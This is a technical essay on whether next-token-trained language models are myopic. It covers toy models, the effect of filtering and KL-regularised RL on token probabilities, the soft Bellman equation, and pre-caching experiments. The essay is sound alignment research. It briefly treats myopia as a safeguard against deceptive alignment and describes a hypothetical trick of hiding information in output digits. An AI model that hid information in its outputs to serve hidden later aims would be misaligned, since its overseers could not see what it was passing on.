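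When someone uses the same model to play, it writes moves that pursue a checkmate several turns ahead. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes the simulator (the model making predictions) from the agent it simulates. The plan serves the simulated chess player's aim of winning, but the simulator doesn't need to share that aim. Steering could work the same way. A model that learned from people who avoid abusive answers might avoid the label "A" because such people would, whether or not the model itself has any aim for the text that follows.

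### A model with a shared part

Caspar Oesterheld, in a comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, proposed a toy model that shows how value myopia and consequence-blindness come apart. The training data consist of an input x and two things to predict, z₁ and then z₂. The model has three parts, f, g₁ and g₂:

y = f(x)

prediction of z₁ = g₁(y)

prediction of z₂ = g₂(y, z₁)

The part f interprets the input, and both predictors read its result y. It may be more efficient to do this work once than to have two separate models. Let ℓ stand for the loss on one prediction. Training then reduces the total

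ℓ( z₁, g₁(f(x)) ) + ℓ( z₂, g₂(f(x), z₁) )

During training, g₂ receives the true z₁ rather than the model's guess, as in teacher forcing. The parameters of g₁ affect only the first loss, those of g₂ affect only the second, and those of f affect both.

Oesterheld's example uses the Fibonacci sequence, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55, 89, where each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. The first task is to predict the x-th number, and the second is to predict the one after it, so for x = 10 the correct answers are 55 and 89. Suppose g₁ is large enough to calculate the x-th number, but g₂ is too small to calculate the next one by itself.

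g₁ could help g₂ by outputting 55.0000000000034, which hides the ninth number, 34, in the decimal places. Then g₂ could add 55 and 34 to get 89. Training will not produce this trick. First, g₂ receives the true value 55, without the hidden digits. Second, the loss on z₂ never adjusts the parameters of g₁, so training would not reinforce the digits even if g₂ did receive them. The digits also make g₁'s own prediction slightly wrong, so training would remove them. Training therefore pushes g₁ to be value-myopic.

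Myopic training also pushes g₁ to be consequence-blind. Suppose that in another dataset z₂ is always 0 when z₁ is 0, but depends on x in a complicated way when z₁ is 1. A predictor could make the second task easier by predicting 0 too often, but training doesn't reward g₁ for this because it only raises the first loss. Training doesn't make g₁ cognitively myopic, though. If the best way to predict z₁ is to work out z₂ first, g₁ will learn to do so, just as a model might work out "orangutan" before choosing the article.

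The shared part f, by contrast, is not value-myopic. In the Fibonacci case, f could calculate 34 and include it in y, where g₂ can read it. If f has limited capacity, this might leave less room for information that g₁ needs. If including 34 raises the loss on z₁ by 0.05 and lowers the loss on z₂ by 0.40, the total loss falls by 0.35, so training favours including it.

Yet f is still consequence-blind, because g₂ receives the true z₁ during training rather than g₁'s guess, so f can't lower the second loss by changing that guess. If g₂ received the guess instead and the gradient could pass back through it, training would push f to make g₁ produce guesses that are useful for g₂. Training on text that a model has written can weaken consequence-blindness for a related reason, since the model's output is then part of the data.

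David Krueger asked whether a model with infinite capacity would still sacrifice accuracy on the next token. Oesterheld thought it would not, because f could then supply everything both predictors need. Another commenter compared the work done for later tokens to the way a processor predicts upcoming instructions and starts on them early, which wastes work if the prediction is wrong.

In a real language model, the calculations at an earlier position partly play the role of f, because later positions can use their results. Strictly myopic training blocks the gradient that would otherwise adjust those calculations for use at later positions.

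### Does myopia within a sentence matter?

We might doubt that this has much to do with planning on the timescales that matter for safety. Beam search, a procedure for generating text, is a good example of the problem. The program keeps several partial texts at once, extends each, and retains those with the highest total probability. *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models* (Cohen and Beck, 2019) explains that this allows choices that look worse at first but may lead to a more probable text overall.

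Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.4, and the most probable continuation has a probability of 0.3 after "A" and 0.9 after "B". A program that always takes the most probable token writes "A". Beam search with two candidates compares 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 with 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and chooses "B". The model and beam search together are no longer myopic within the answer, because they choose a less probable first token to get a more probable sequence. But the model's parameters haven't changed, and it is hard to believe that adding beam search would make a harmless model deceptive.

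Looking further ahead in this way doesn't reliably improve the writing. Cohen and Beck report that several studies found worse results with very wide beams. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (Meister, Cotterell and Vieira, 2020) reports that finding the single most probable text often gives poor results.

The objection is right that trading one token against another is not evidence of long-term aims. One commenter on Murphy and Kinniment's post also doubted that this kind of myopia was among the five most important risk factors for deceptive alignment. However, beam search can't explain the 2022 steering result. Murphy and Kinniment measured the probabilities the models gave to the first token, and the model calculates those before beam search uses them, so if foresight caused the lean, it was inside the model.

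That difference also matters for safety. Developers choose whether to use beam search, and they know what it maximises and how many tokens it covers. If a model had learned to look ahead, they wouldn't know what it was maximising or how far ahead it looked. Hubinger's argument for checking single steps applies here, since finding any learned optimisation over several tokens would be a reason to ask how far it extends. Finding none would be only partly reassuring, because an agent that values nothing beyond the present can still refuse to press the button.

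The table applies the senses to the examples. The first two rows assume that the model does infer what is coming. The last column uses the version of Murphy and Kinniment's definition about text the model writes itself.

| Example | Considers later text? | Gives up present accuracy for later accuracy? | Chooses output for its effects? | Myopic for Murphy and Kinniment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing "an" because "orangutan" is likely | Yes | No | No | Yes |
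| Predicting a strong player's chess move | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| g₁ in the Fibonacci example | No | No | No | Yes |
| f in the Fibonacci example, with limited capacity | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Choosing "~!@" to reach the string of a's | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model combined with beam search | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but the model itself is unchanged |

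## How next-token probabilities come to reflect later text

Myopic training can produce a model that avoids a harmless token because of the text that tends to follow it. This can happen when developers select the training text by how it ends. The selection makes the token rarer, and next-token training fits the model to the frequencies in the selected text.

### A next-token probability is a sum over endings

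Suppose a model answers a prompt with an option label followed by a remark, and can give only three answers:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "A", then a toxic remark | 0.45 |
| "A", then a clean remark | 0.05 |
| "B", then a clean remark | 0.50 |

The model starts with "A" half the time, because 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. The same addition works for any model and any prompt: the probability of a first token is the total probability of all the answers that begin with it. Further into an answer, we divide one total by another:

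P(next token | text so far) = P(answers that begin with the text so far, then this token) / P(answers that begin with the text so far)

After "A", for example, a toxic remark has a probability of 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9.

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a general procedure. The procedure sums the probabilities of complete answers over the last token, then over the one before it, and so on back to the first. Dividing each total by the total for the text one token shorter gives the next-token probabilities, and multiplying these together by the chain rule recovers the probabilities of the complete answers. Each set of next-token probabilities therefore matches exactly one distribution over whole answers, and vice versa. Making certain whole answers rarer must change some next-token probabilities, possibly including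 that of the first token.

### Removing the answers that end badly

Suppose developers sample many answers from this model and keep only the non-toxic ones for filtered fine-tuning. When they throw out a toxic answer, they throw out all of its tokens, including the harmless label at the start. A label that often led to toxic text is therefore rarer in the remaining data than it was in the samples. A model that fits this data well will give the label a lower probability, even though the ratings never enter the loss.

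Some made-up numbers show the size of the effect. Let "A" and "B" start at 50:50, and let *t* be the probability that toxic text follows "A". Toxic text never follows "B". If developers keep only the clean answers, then

P(A) = 0.5 × (1 − *t*) / (0.5 × (1 − *t*) + 0.5) = (1 − *t*) / (2 − *t*)

Of 1,000 sampled answers, 500 begin with "A" and 500 with "B". With *t* = 0.9, the developers discard 450 of the "A" answers, so P(A) is 50 / 550, or about 0.09. With *t* = 0.1, they discard only 50, so P(A) is 450 / 950, or about 0.47. The log-odds of "B" over "A" are 2.3 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

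The same reasoning applies to any token at any point in an answer:

new probability = old probability × (share kept among answers with this token) / (share kept among all answers from this point)

For "A" with *t* = 0.9, this gives 0.5 × 0.10 / 0.55, which is again 0.09. A token loses probability whenever the answers that contain it survive less often than the alternatives.

In this example, a model that fitted the remaining answers perfectly would never write toxic text, even after "A", because every remaining answer is clean. It would still choose "A" only 9% of the time, because that probability reflects what followed "A" in the samples the developers collected, not what the model would write now. If the model chose labels by looking ahead at its own text, it would not avoid "A", since clean text would follow either label.

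This explanation moves the foresight to the raters, who read each answer to the end and whose ratings supply the information about endings. If developers repeat the cycle many times with samples from the latest version of the model, the process also begins to resemble reinforcement learning. But the explanation doesn't require the finished model to have foresight, only to learn how common each label is in each kind of context.

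Selection of this kind could explain the steering in the fine-tuned GPT-3 models, since OpenAI trained most of them partly on samples that labellers had given top ratings, but nobody has shown that it does. OpenAI's short description of FeedME omits how many of the prompts offered labelled options and how often the sampled answers to such prompts turned abusive. There may have been no such prompts, in which case the models must have generalised from something else.

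In most of the 2022 prompts, a single letter was a complete answer, so toxic text would often not have followed "A", and *t* would have been low. Filtering answers to prompts like these would produce only a small lean, so a larger one would have to carry over from prompts where the full text usually did follow the label.

### Penalising bad endings instead

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty leads to a similar result by another route. Write R(y) for the reward of a whole answer y, π₀ for the original model and β for the strength of the penalty. The objective is the average of

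R(y) − β × ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

If training could choose any distribution at all, the best one would be

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp( R(y) / β ) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

To see why this is the optimum, we can rearrange the formula for π\* to get R(y) = β × ln( π\*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β × ln Z. Putting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

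β × ln Z − β × KL(π, π\*)

where KL(π, π\*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Training can't change the first term. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so the objective is highest there.

Suppose a toxic answer earns 3β less reward than a clean one. Its weight is then multiplied by e⁻³, or about 0.05. In the example with *t* = 0.9, the 450 toxic answers count as about 22, so the answers that begin with "A" count as 72 in total, against 500 for "B". P(A) is about 0.13. These are the results for three values of *t*:

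| Chance of toxic text after "A" (*t*) | P(A) if only clean answers remain | P(A) if toxic answers have weight e⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The two columns are close because filtering is the extreme case of the same operation, giving toxic answers a weight of zero. A researcher who saw a model choose "A" about a tenth of the time could not tell from this number which method produced it.

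The KL penalty makes training favor "B". Without it, an answer that began with "A" and continued with clean text would get the same reward as one that began with "B", so the model could keep choosing "A" half the time as long as it always continued with clean text. But the original model rarely wrote clean text after "A", so making it much more likely there incurs a large penalty. Choosing "B" more often incurs a smaller one. At the optimum with *t* = 0.9, training does both: P(A) falls to 0.13, and the probability of toxic text after "A" falls from 90% to about 31%.

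All these figures describe the best possible distribution, which an actual training run may never reach.

### The soft Bellman equation

Only two tokens matter in the example. Blondel and colleagues give a result for answers of any length, first released in December 2025 and revised in 2026, that connects two ways of defining a probability distribution over texts.

An **energy-based model** gives every complete answer a single score and makes its probability proportional to *e* raised to that score. The optimum π\* above has this form, with a score of R(y) / β + ln π₀(y). An energy-based model takes whole answers into account by definition, but it is very hard to use because turning scores into probabilities requires adding up a term for every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ answers of 20 tokens. So although developers know the formula for the ideal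 result of reinforcement learning, they still have to train a model to approximate it.

An **autoregressive model** is the familiar kind, which gives a score to each possible next token. These scores are the logits.

To connect the two, Blondel and colleagues split the score of a whole answer into amounts for its individual tokens. Let r(s, y) be the amount for writing token y after text s. If the score can't be divided naturally, because a rater judged only the finished answer, the whole amount can go to the last token. The energy-based model and the autoregressive model then give every answer the same probability if the logits are

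q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s, y)

where V(s, y) is the soft value of the point reached after writing y:

V(s, y) = ln( sum of exp( q ) over all possible tokens after y )

Nothing follows the token that ends the answer, so its q equals r. Working backwards from there gives the other logits, one position at a time.

Formulas of this kind are called Bellman equations in reinforcement learning. They set the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to. An ordinary Bellman equation uses only the best next action to value that situation. The "soft" version counts all the actions, giving more weight to the better ones, so the value is higher when there are more good ways to continue. For example, if there are two possible continuations and they score 5 and 0, the soft value is about 5.01. If both score 5, it is about 5.69.

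The equation follows from the chain rule. In an energy-based model, an answer's probability is proportional to exp(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …), where r₁ is the amount for its first token, r₂ for its second, and so on. To find the probability of a particular next token, we add up this quantity over all the endings that could follow it. Every term includes the token's own factor, exp(r), so we can take that factor outside the sum. The logarithm of the remaining sum is V, so the token's total is exp(r) × exp(V) = exp(r + V). Dividing this by the sum of the totals for all possible next tokens gives the token's probability, so r + V is its logit.

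Applied to the labels, with *t* = 0.9 and the penalty from before, the equation gives:

V after "A" = ln( 0.1 + 0.9 × e⁻³ ) ≈ −1.93

V after "B" = ln( 1 ) = 0

q(A) = ln( 0.5 ) − 1.93 ≈ −2.62

q(B) = ln( 0.5 ) + 0 ≈ −0.69

The label's own term, ln 0.5, is the same for both, so the whole difference in logits, 1.93, comes from V. That difference gives the same P(A) of 0.13 as before. So at the optimum, even a neutral token's logit includes a measure of how good the endings after it are.

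Blondel and colleagues also show that the two kinds of model have equivalent minima when they learn from example answers. If an energy-based model that scores complete answers and an autoregressive model trained with teacher forcing both reach the lowest possible loss on the same prompts and answers, they end up with the same distribution over answers, and the equation converts one model's scores into the other's. Training the autoregressive model doesn't require calculating V, because fitting the next-token frequencies is enough.

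They checked this with artificial language models tiny enough for a computer to add up every possible answer. The energy-based model used a Transformer that could read the whole answer in both directions, and the autoregressive model used one that could read only earlier tokens. Both approached the same minimum loss. Their losses also stayed very close throughout training, which the theory hadn't predicted. When they converted the scores with the equation, the two sets of logits also agreed.

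### Why the equation doesn't show planning

We can write the logits of any next-token model in this form, however crude the model is, by calculating V from the logits and setting r = q − V. The presence of V in the logits therefore doesn't show that a good next-token predictor must look ahead.

A program that picks every token by tossing a coin between two words doesn't plan anything, but it still satisfies the equation. All its logits are 0. Before the last token, V is ln 2 and r is −ln 2, which add up to 0.

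The result describes which probabilities a model assigns given each input, and many different calculations can produce the same probabilities. In the lay summary of *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Blondel and colleagues write that a model which predicts the next word perfectly is "inherently acting as if it had planned out its entire response in advance". The words "as if" are essential because a model can match a planner's probabilities either by planning or by using some pattern in the context that happens to correlate with good and bad endings.

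On option-label prompts, the toxic text beside a label is such a pattern, and a model can use it to estimate V for "A" from the prompt alone. The association and chain-rule explanations are therefore compatible. The chain rule explains why training on selected text favours giving the helpful label a higher probability, and association is one way a network can do this.

### Greedy and far-sighted prediction

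Under Murphy and Kinniment's definition, a non-myopic model accepts a higher loss on the next token to lower its total loss. A commenter on their post offered a rough argument that a model which predicts well cannot lower its total loss this way.

The argument depends on the cross-entropy loss being proper, which means that a forecaster gets the lowest average loss by reporting the true probabilities. If "A" is the next token 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 gives an average loss of about 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.76 for a forecast of 0.9.

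For a longer text, the average total loss is

unavoidable loss + error on token 1 + error on token 2 + error on token 3 + …

where each error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's at that position. No error can be less than zero, and all of them are zero when the model reports the true probabilities everywhere. A greedy predictor, which minimises only the error on the next token, reports the true probabilities for that token. A far-sighted predictor, which minimises the total, reports exactly the same ones.

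In the filtered data from the first example, "A" begins 9% of the remaining answers, so both predictors give it a probability of 0.09. If a model lowered this to 0.05 to avoid "A" even more, its average loss on the label would rise by about 0.014. Its loss on the following text would stay the same, because that text and its context come from the data. A greedy predictor would therefore learn to give "A" a probability of 0.09, without sacrificing any accuracy.

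The commenter concluded that the definition was not a good one. A model whose loss was not proper could depart from the true probabilities in many ways, so the commenter doubted that "non-myopic" would usefully describe it. Influence across episodes seemed a clearer warning sign to the commenter. Developers assume that separate completions are independent given the training data and the prompt, and a model that coordinated them would violate that assumption.

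The argument applies only to a model that can output the true probabilities in every context, which a network with limited capacity may be unable to do. It also requires that we measure the loss on fixed text, not on text the model generates.

### Three ways to make a model inoffensive

In another exchange under the post, a commenter described three versions of a model that faces a random choice of this kind. The commenter asked Murphy whether he expected each version to lean away from the offensive answer, and whether he would call that lean myopic.

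As in the earlier example, the prompt introduces a conversation with an AI that says nothing offensive. Murphy expected the model's next-token probabilities to favor words likely to lead to inoffensive text, and called this consistent with myopia.

In distillation, developers fine-tune the model to imitate a second model that does have the prompt. Murphy again expected a lean, but he couldn't confirm how the fine-tuning worked. If it still trained the model on single next tokens, he would call the lean myopic. If it trained the model on completions of several tokens, which he thought more likely, the lean probably came from non-myopia.

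In the reinforcement learning case, developers reward the model at the end of each conversation according to whether it said anything offensive. Murphy thought a lean was likely, though worth testing for, and that it would more likely be a symptom of non-myopic thinking. After a few hours' thought, he hadn't found a plausible myopic procedure that this training would produce and that would lead to the lean. He invited others to look for one.

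The commenter couldn't see what separated the three cases. In each, the model avoids tokens that would naturally lead to offensive text, so the commenter thought we should call it myopic in all of them or in none. Murphy answered that the difference lay in whether the prompt explicitly asks for inoffensive speech and whether the model has had substantial training on multi-token completions. He admitted that this was not an ideal way to check for myopic thinking, and would have preferred to inspect the model's internal workings if the tools had been good enough.

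The mathematics supports the commenter on how the finished models behave. Suppose the prompt makes the model write as if somebody had removed all its offensive answers. With *t* = 0.9, it then chooses "A" 9% of the time. A perfect copy of it does the same, and so does the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty if the punishment for offensive answers is severe enough. All three could give every token the same probability here, in which case no test of their answers to such prompts could tell them apart.

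In his second criterion, Murphy also confuses the length of the training text with how training scores it. Ordinary pretraining uses texts of thousands of tokens, yet he considers it myopic. If developers distil a model by having it predict the prompted model's complete answers, the loss still splits into one term per token, and each term measures only the prediction of that token. By the chain rule, the distilled model would learn the same probabilities if it trained directly on the prompted model's next-token probabilities. Distillation therefore belongs in the same category as the prompted model under either method.

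Reinforcement learning is different as a training procedure because each token's score depends on text the model wrote after it. That difference alone doesn't show what the finished model calculates. The association rule that Murphy and Kinniment described in the post seems to be the kind of myopic procedure Murphy was looking for, since it would raise the reward without using anything beyond the prompt.

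Another comment on the post took a similar view of RLHF. A pretrained model already calculates properties of the next token that amount to predictions about later text. The comment argued that, to a first approximation, RLHF finds those predictions and uses them in whatever way raises the reward fastest. If that makes the model non-myopic, it can't be because the model has started to consider entirely different properties of the next token, or to do something that next-token training could never have taught it. This seems plausible for a brief round of fine-tuning, but less certain for long reinforcement learning, which has more opportunity to create new abilities.

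### What a finite network can learn

Blondel and colleagues' proof of equivalent minima assumes a model that can represent any function, like a table with a separate entry for every combination of context and token. Real networks have a fixed size and have to generalise from limited data. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that their result leaves out two kinds of error. A network may be unable to represent the ideal logits, and training may fail to find them even if it can.

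For a network that comes close to the ideal logits, they prove a limit on how far the whole-answer distributions can differ:

KL divergence ≤ 2 × T × (largest error in any logit)

where T is the maximum length of an answer. With answers of up to 200 tokens and logits that are never wrong by more than 0.01, the divergence can be at most 4. That is a weak guarantee. By comparison, changing a single choice from 50:50 to 90:10 produces a divergence of about 0.37. The formula gives only the worst case, in which small errors keep adding up, and the true divergence may be much smaller.

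Blondel and colleagues also show that, for any energy-based model, some Transformer can approximate the ideal logits as closely as we like. The proof requires the network's internal representation of each token to grow with the size of the vocabulary. It shows only that suitable parameters exist, and gradient descent might never find them.

An energy-based model can score a finished answer with all of its text available. An autoregressive model has to estimate V, which covers every possible future, from only the text so far. Similarly, it is easy to check a completed sudoku, but choosing the first number well may require solving most of the puzzle. Blondel and colleagues describe the autoregressive model's task as a double burden on the logits, and leave open how much harder this makes learning.

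Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a simple task on which next-token training fails for this kind of reason. The prompt describes a star-shaped network of numbered points, with several arms leading from a central point. It lists the links between neighbouring points in random order and names the point at the end of one arm. The model has to write the path from the centre to that point.

Only the first step, choosing the right arm, is hard. The model could get it right by starting from the end point and tracing the links back to the centre. Every later step is easy if the path so far is correct, because only one link leads onwards. Teacher forcing always supplies the correct path so far, so the model quickly learns to look up the next link. The later tokens then have almost no loss left, so only the loss on the first step can train the model to trace an arm, and that wasn't enough. The trained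 models, which included Transformers and another type of network called Mamba, did no better than choosing an arm at random. With five arms, that means reaching the right end point about 20% of the time.

This failure doesn't contradict the result on minima. On the first step, a model that guesses among five arms has an average loss of ln 5, or about 1.6, while one that always chooses correctly has a loss of zero. Next-token training therefore favours the model that finds the right arm, but gradient descent got stuck before reaching it. Blondel and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of reaching the minimum, not to the objective. They cite a 2024 study by Frydenlund that attributes such failures to spurious patterns, which models learn when the training signal is weak, and not to any built-in inability to plan. They also cite Foster, Block and Misra (2024), who found that learning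 to copy an expert's actions one at a time doesn't have to require more demonstrations as the task gets longer.

This reading seems right, but it is of little use to a developer whose model can't solve the task, because a minimum that training never finds has no effect on how the model behaves.

The order of the tokens can determine whether a model learns a task. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that models could learn the star task when they wrote the path backwards, from the end point to the centre, since every step is then a simple lookup. A commenter on Murphy and Kinniment's post had made a similar suggestion. A text may have a natural order of causes that differs from the order of its words, as when a writer decides on an ending before writing the beginning. It might be easier for a model to learn the probabilities in that natural order and derive the next-token probabilities from them.

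Option-label prompts are much easier than the star task because the abuse is right beside its label, so the model doesn't have to trace a chain of links to discover where "A" leads. The failure on the star task therefore does little to weaken the myopic explanation of the 2022 result, but it does limit how far we can extend that explanation. If a model could discover the bad ending only through several steps of reasoning, next-token training on filtered text might leave it with no tendency to avoid the label that leads there, even though that label had become rare in the data.

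## Gradients that reach back to earlier positions

The loss at each position measures a single prediction, but a Transformer doesn't make its predictions separately. At each position, every layer updates a list of numbers called a hidden state, and the model turns the final hidden state into logits. Through attention, each layer can also use the hidden states of earlier positions. A late prediction therefore depends on calculations from much earlier in the text. Ordinary next-token training isn't strictly myopic, because when gradient descent lowers the loss on a late prediction, it adjusts those earlier calculations too.

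*How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the example of a text that begins "The Eiffel Tower". The next token is very probably "is", and a model can predict that without knowing where the tower stands. But the essay cites research on ROME, a method for editing facts inside a model, as evidence that language models retrieve facts about a noun as soon as it appears, long before those facts are needed to answer a question.

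### The gradient as a double sum

A Transformer uses the same parameters, θ, at every position. To separate their effects, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, imagine that each position has its own copy: θ₁, θ₂ and so on up to θₙ. Write ℓⱼ for the average loss at position j. A position can read earlier positions but not later ones, so ℓⱼ depends only on the copies from θ₁ to θⱼ. With all the copies set back to the same values, the gradient of the total loss is

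Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ / ∂θᵢ, with i running from 1 to n and j running from i to n

Each term measures how the loss at position j would change if we changed the parameters slightly at position i and nowhere else. A text with three predictions has six such terms:

| | Loss at 1 | Loss at 2 | Loss at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation at 1 | ∂ℓ₁/∂θ₁ | ∂ℓ₂/∂θ₁ | ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₁ |
| Computation at 2 | 0 | ∂ℓ₂/∂θ₂ | ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₂ |
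| Computation at 3 | 0 | 0 | ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₃ |

The terms on the diagonal train each position to make its own prediction. Those above the diagonal, where i is less than j, train a position to help with later predictions. Strictly myopic training deletes all the terms above the diagonal, which are 2,016 of the 2,080 terms in a text with 64 predictions. The deleted terms are fairly weak, though. Wu and colleagues measured both parts of the gradient in Pythia-410M, an open model with public checkpoints from throughout its training, and found that the diagonal part was always larger.

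During training, later positions read a copy of the earlier hidden states that passes no gradient back. The model still uses its whole context. Attention turns each earlier hidden state into a key, which helps determine how much a later position reads from it, and a value, which is what the later position reads. Wu and colleagues treat the weights that compute keys and values as part of the later position's computation, so the loss at that position still trains them. A strictly myopic model can therefore learn to find and use whatever an earlier hidden state contains, but it can't learn to store information there for later positions to use.

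### Pre-caching, breadcrumbs and the myopia gap

An earlier hidden state could come to be useful later in two ways. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position that doesn't help the prediction there but helps later ones. Breadcrumbs are features that the model computes for the present prediction and that happen to help later ones too. For instance, recognizing that a text is a recipe helps a model predict the next word and also most of the words after it, so no gradient from a later loss is needed to explain why the hidden state contains that information.

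To measure how much pre-caching matters, Wu and colleagues need a precise definition of a strictly myopic model. Write ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ) for the loss at position i when all the earlier positions use the parameters θ̃ and position i itself uses θ. The parameters θ̃ are strictly myopic if

θ̃ minimises, over all θ, the sum Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)

No other parameters would do better at the present predictions, given the hidden states that θ̃ produces at earlier positions. Those hidden states must stay fixed in this comparison, because if they changed along with the parameters used at the present position, the minimum would again favour parameters that prepare useful hidden states.

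The myopia gap is then

(lowest total loss of any strictly myopic model) − (lowest total loss of any model)

The gap can't be negative, because the second minimum covers every model, including the strictly myopic ones. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the gap is small.

Wu and colleagues prove that deleting the terms above the diagonal does lead to a model of this kind, for a suitable step size, if the sum in the definition meets three conditions. It must be smooth, strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), and "forward-biased", which roughly means that the present position's parameters affect it more than the past positions' do. An invented example with a single parameter shows why the last condition matters. Suppose the best present setting is always 1 plus half the past setting. Starting from 0, training moves towards 2, where the past and present settings are equal.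 If the best present setting is instead 1 plus twice the past setting, it moves away faster than training can approach it.

Forward bias is plausible for a Transformer, since the past affects a prediction only through attention. But the loss of a real network isn't convex, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular training run will find the best strictly myopic model. The gaps that researchers measure are estimates based on the models their runs produced.

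A small gap can also hide a lot of pre-caching. The gap combines a cost and a saving. Without pre-caching, later predictions get worse, but present predictions may improve because the model no longer spends effort on the future. If the cost is 0.32 and the saving 0.30, the gap is only 0.02, even though the ordinary model gives up a great deal of present accuracy. Wu and colleagues therefore define a second quantity, the local myopia bonus, for a particular trained model with parameters θ\*:

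max over θ of Σᵢ [ ℓᵢ(θ\*, …, θ\*) − ℓᵢ(θ\*, …, θ\*, θ) ]

To estimate how much accuracy on the present prediction the trained model gives up, they freeze it and train a second model that takes the hidden states at past positions from the frozen one. No later position uses the second model's own hidden states, so it only has to make the present prediction. The estimate is the amount by which the second model outperforms the frozen one.

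### Tasks that reward preparation

Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task in which pre-caching should be very valuable. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and the result of a biased coin toss that comes up heads with probability p. It has to output

xₙ, if the coin shows tails

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀), if the coin shows heads

The output at position n never depends on the sine of 10xₙ, but the output at any of the next ten positions may. A two-layer Transformer can solve the task by computing one sine per position in its first layer, then adding up ten of them in its second. If the first layer hasn't computed the sines, the second has to compute all ten at once from the raw numbers, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

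They trained two-layer models on 30 million sequences for each of four values of p. The table shows the loss divided by p so that the columns are comparable. A model that always output zero would score 1.26.

| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Strictly myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The ordinary models nearly solved the task, while the strictly myopic ones did little or no better than answering zero. The ordinary model pre-cached even at p = 0.01, where there is about a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will use a given sine. Ordinary training evidently favours preparing for an event that probably won't happen, as long as the preparation uses few enough of the model's resources.

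Linear probes showed where the ordinary models computed the sines. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, fitted to predict some quantity. The probes could recover sin(10xₙ) after the first layer but not before it. They could recover the earlier sines only after the second layer, and those sines all lay along a single direction in the hidden state, as one would expect if the model stored just their sum. The probes themselves can't have computed the sines, because the linear correlation between xₙ and sin(10xₙ) is below 10⁻²⁰.

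The strictly myopic model's loss stayed at its starting level for the entire run, while the ordinary model's loss was close to zero for most of it, according to a reply from the researchers reported in *Distillation of do language models plan for future tokens* (2024), a plain-language summary of the research. They can't rule out that more training would have led to a sudden improvement, but nothing suggested that one was coming.

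Two simpler tasks show more exactly what the missing gradients do. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, gave two-layer models ten random tokens. In one task, the model had to name the most frequent token. Attention can do this in a single step, and strictly myopic models learned it perfectly. In the other task, the model had to name the token that had most often come directly after an "A", which takes two steps. Each position has to record whether the token before it was "A", and a later position has to collect those records. The first step doesn't help to predict the next random token. Ordinary models were right 99% of the time and strictly myopic ones 76%.

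Wu and colleagues found a similar result when they trained models the size of GPT-2 to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. Both kinds of training worked almost perfectly when either number had three digits or fewer. With a four-digit and an eight-digit number, the ordinary model got 99% of the answers exactly right and the strictly myopic model got 26%.

In another test, Wu and colleagues padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros, to a length of five or ten digits. The extra zeros carry no information, but they give the model more positions to compute at. With the longer padding, the ordinary model improved, reaching 99% even on pairs of five-digit numbers, while the strictly myopic model fell from 39% to 5% on the same pairs. Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic training didn't push the model to compute anything useful at the padding zeros, and that the longer input made the relevant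 digits harder to find.

### How much does ordinary text need it?

These tasks prove that Transformers can learn to pre-cache, but their designers chose them because preparation pays. For ordinary text, Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens from MS MARCO, a collection of web text and search questions. They compared four versions by their average loss per token on text held back from training:

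| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Strictly myopic | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic (reads the ordinary model's past hidden states) | 3.26 |
| Unable to read any earlier position | 5.33 |

The estimated myopia gap is 3.40 − 3.28 = 0.12. On a typical token, the ordinary model assigns about 13% more probability to the correct answer than the strictly myopic one does, for example 0.45 rather than 0.40. Access to earlier positions lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05. The strictly myopic model achieves 1.93 of that reduction, or 94%, without any training to prepare for later tokens. Most of the useful information is present at earlier positions anyway, as the breadcrumbs hypothesis predicts.

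The local myopia bonus is 3.28 − 3.26 = 0.02, so the ordinary model gave up very little present accuracy. This rules out the case in which a large reduction in present accuracy is nearly cancelled by a large benefit to later predictions.

The trade-off is clearer in the losses at individual positions. On a long sample from a collection of books, the strictly myopic model had a lower loss than the ordinary one at the start of each passage, where there are few earlier tokens to use and it can devote all its capacity to the next token. It soon fell behind as the ordinary model began to benefit from its preparation at earlier positions.

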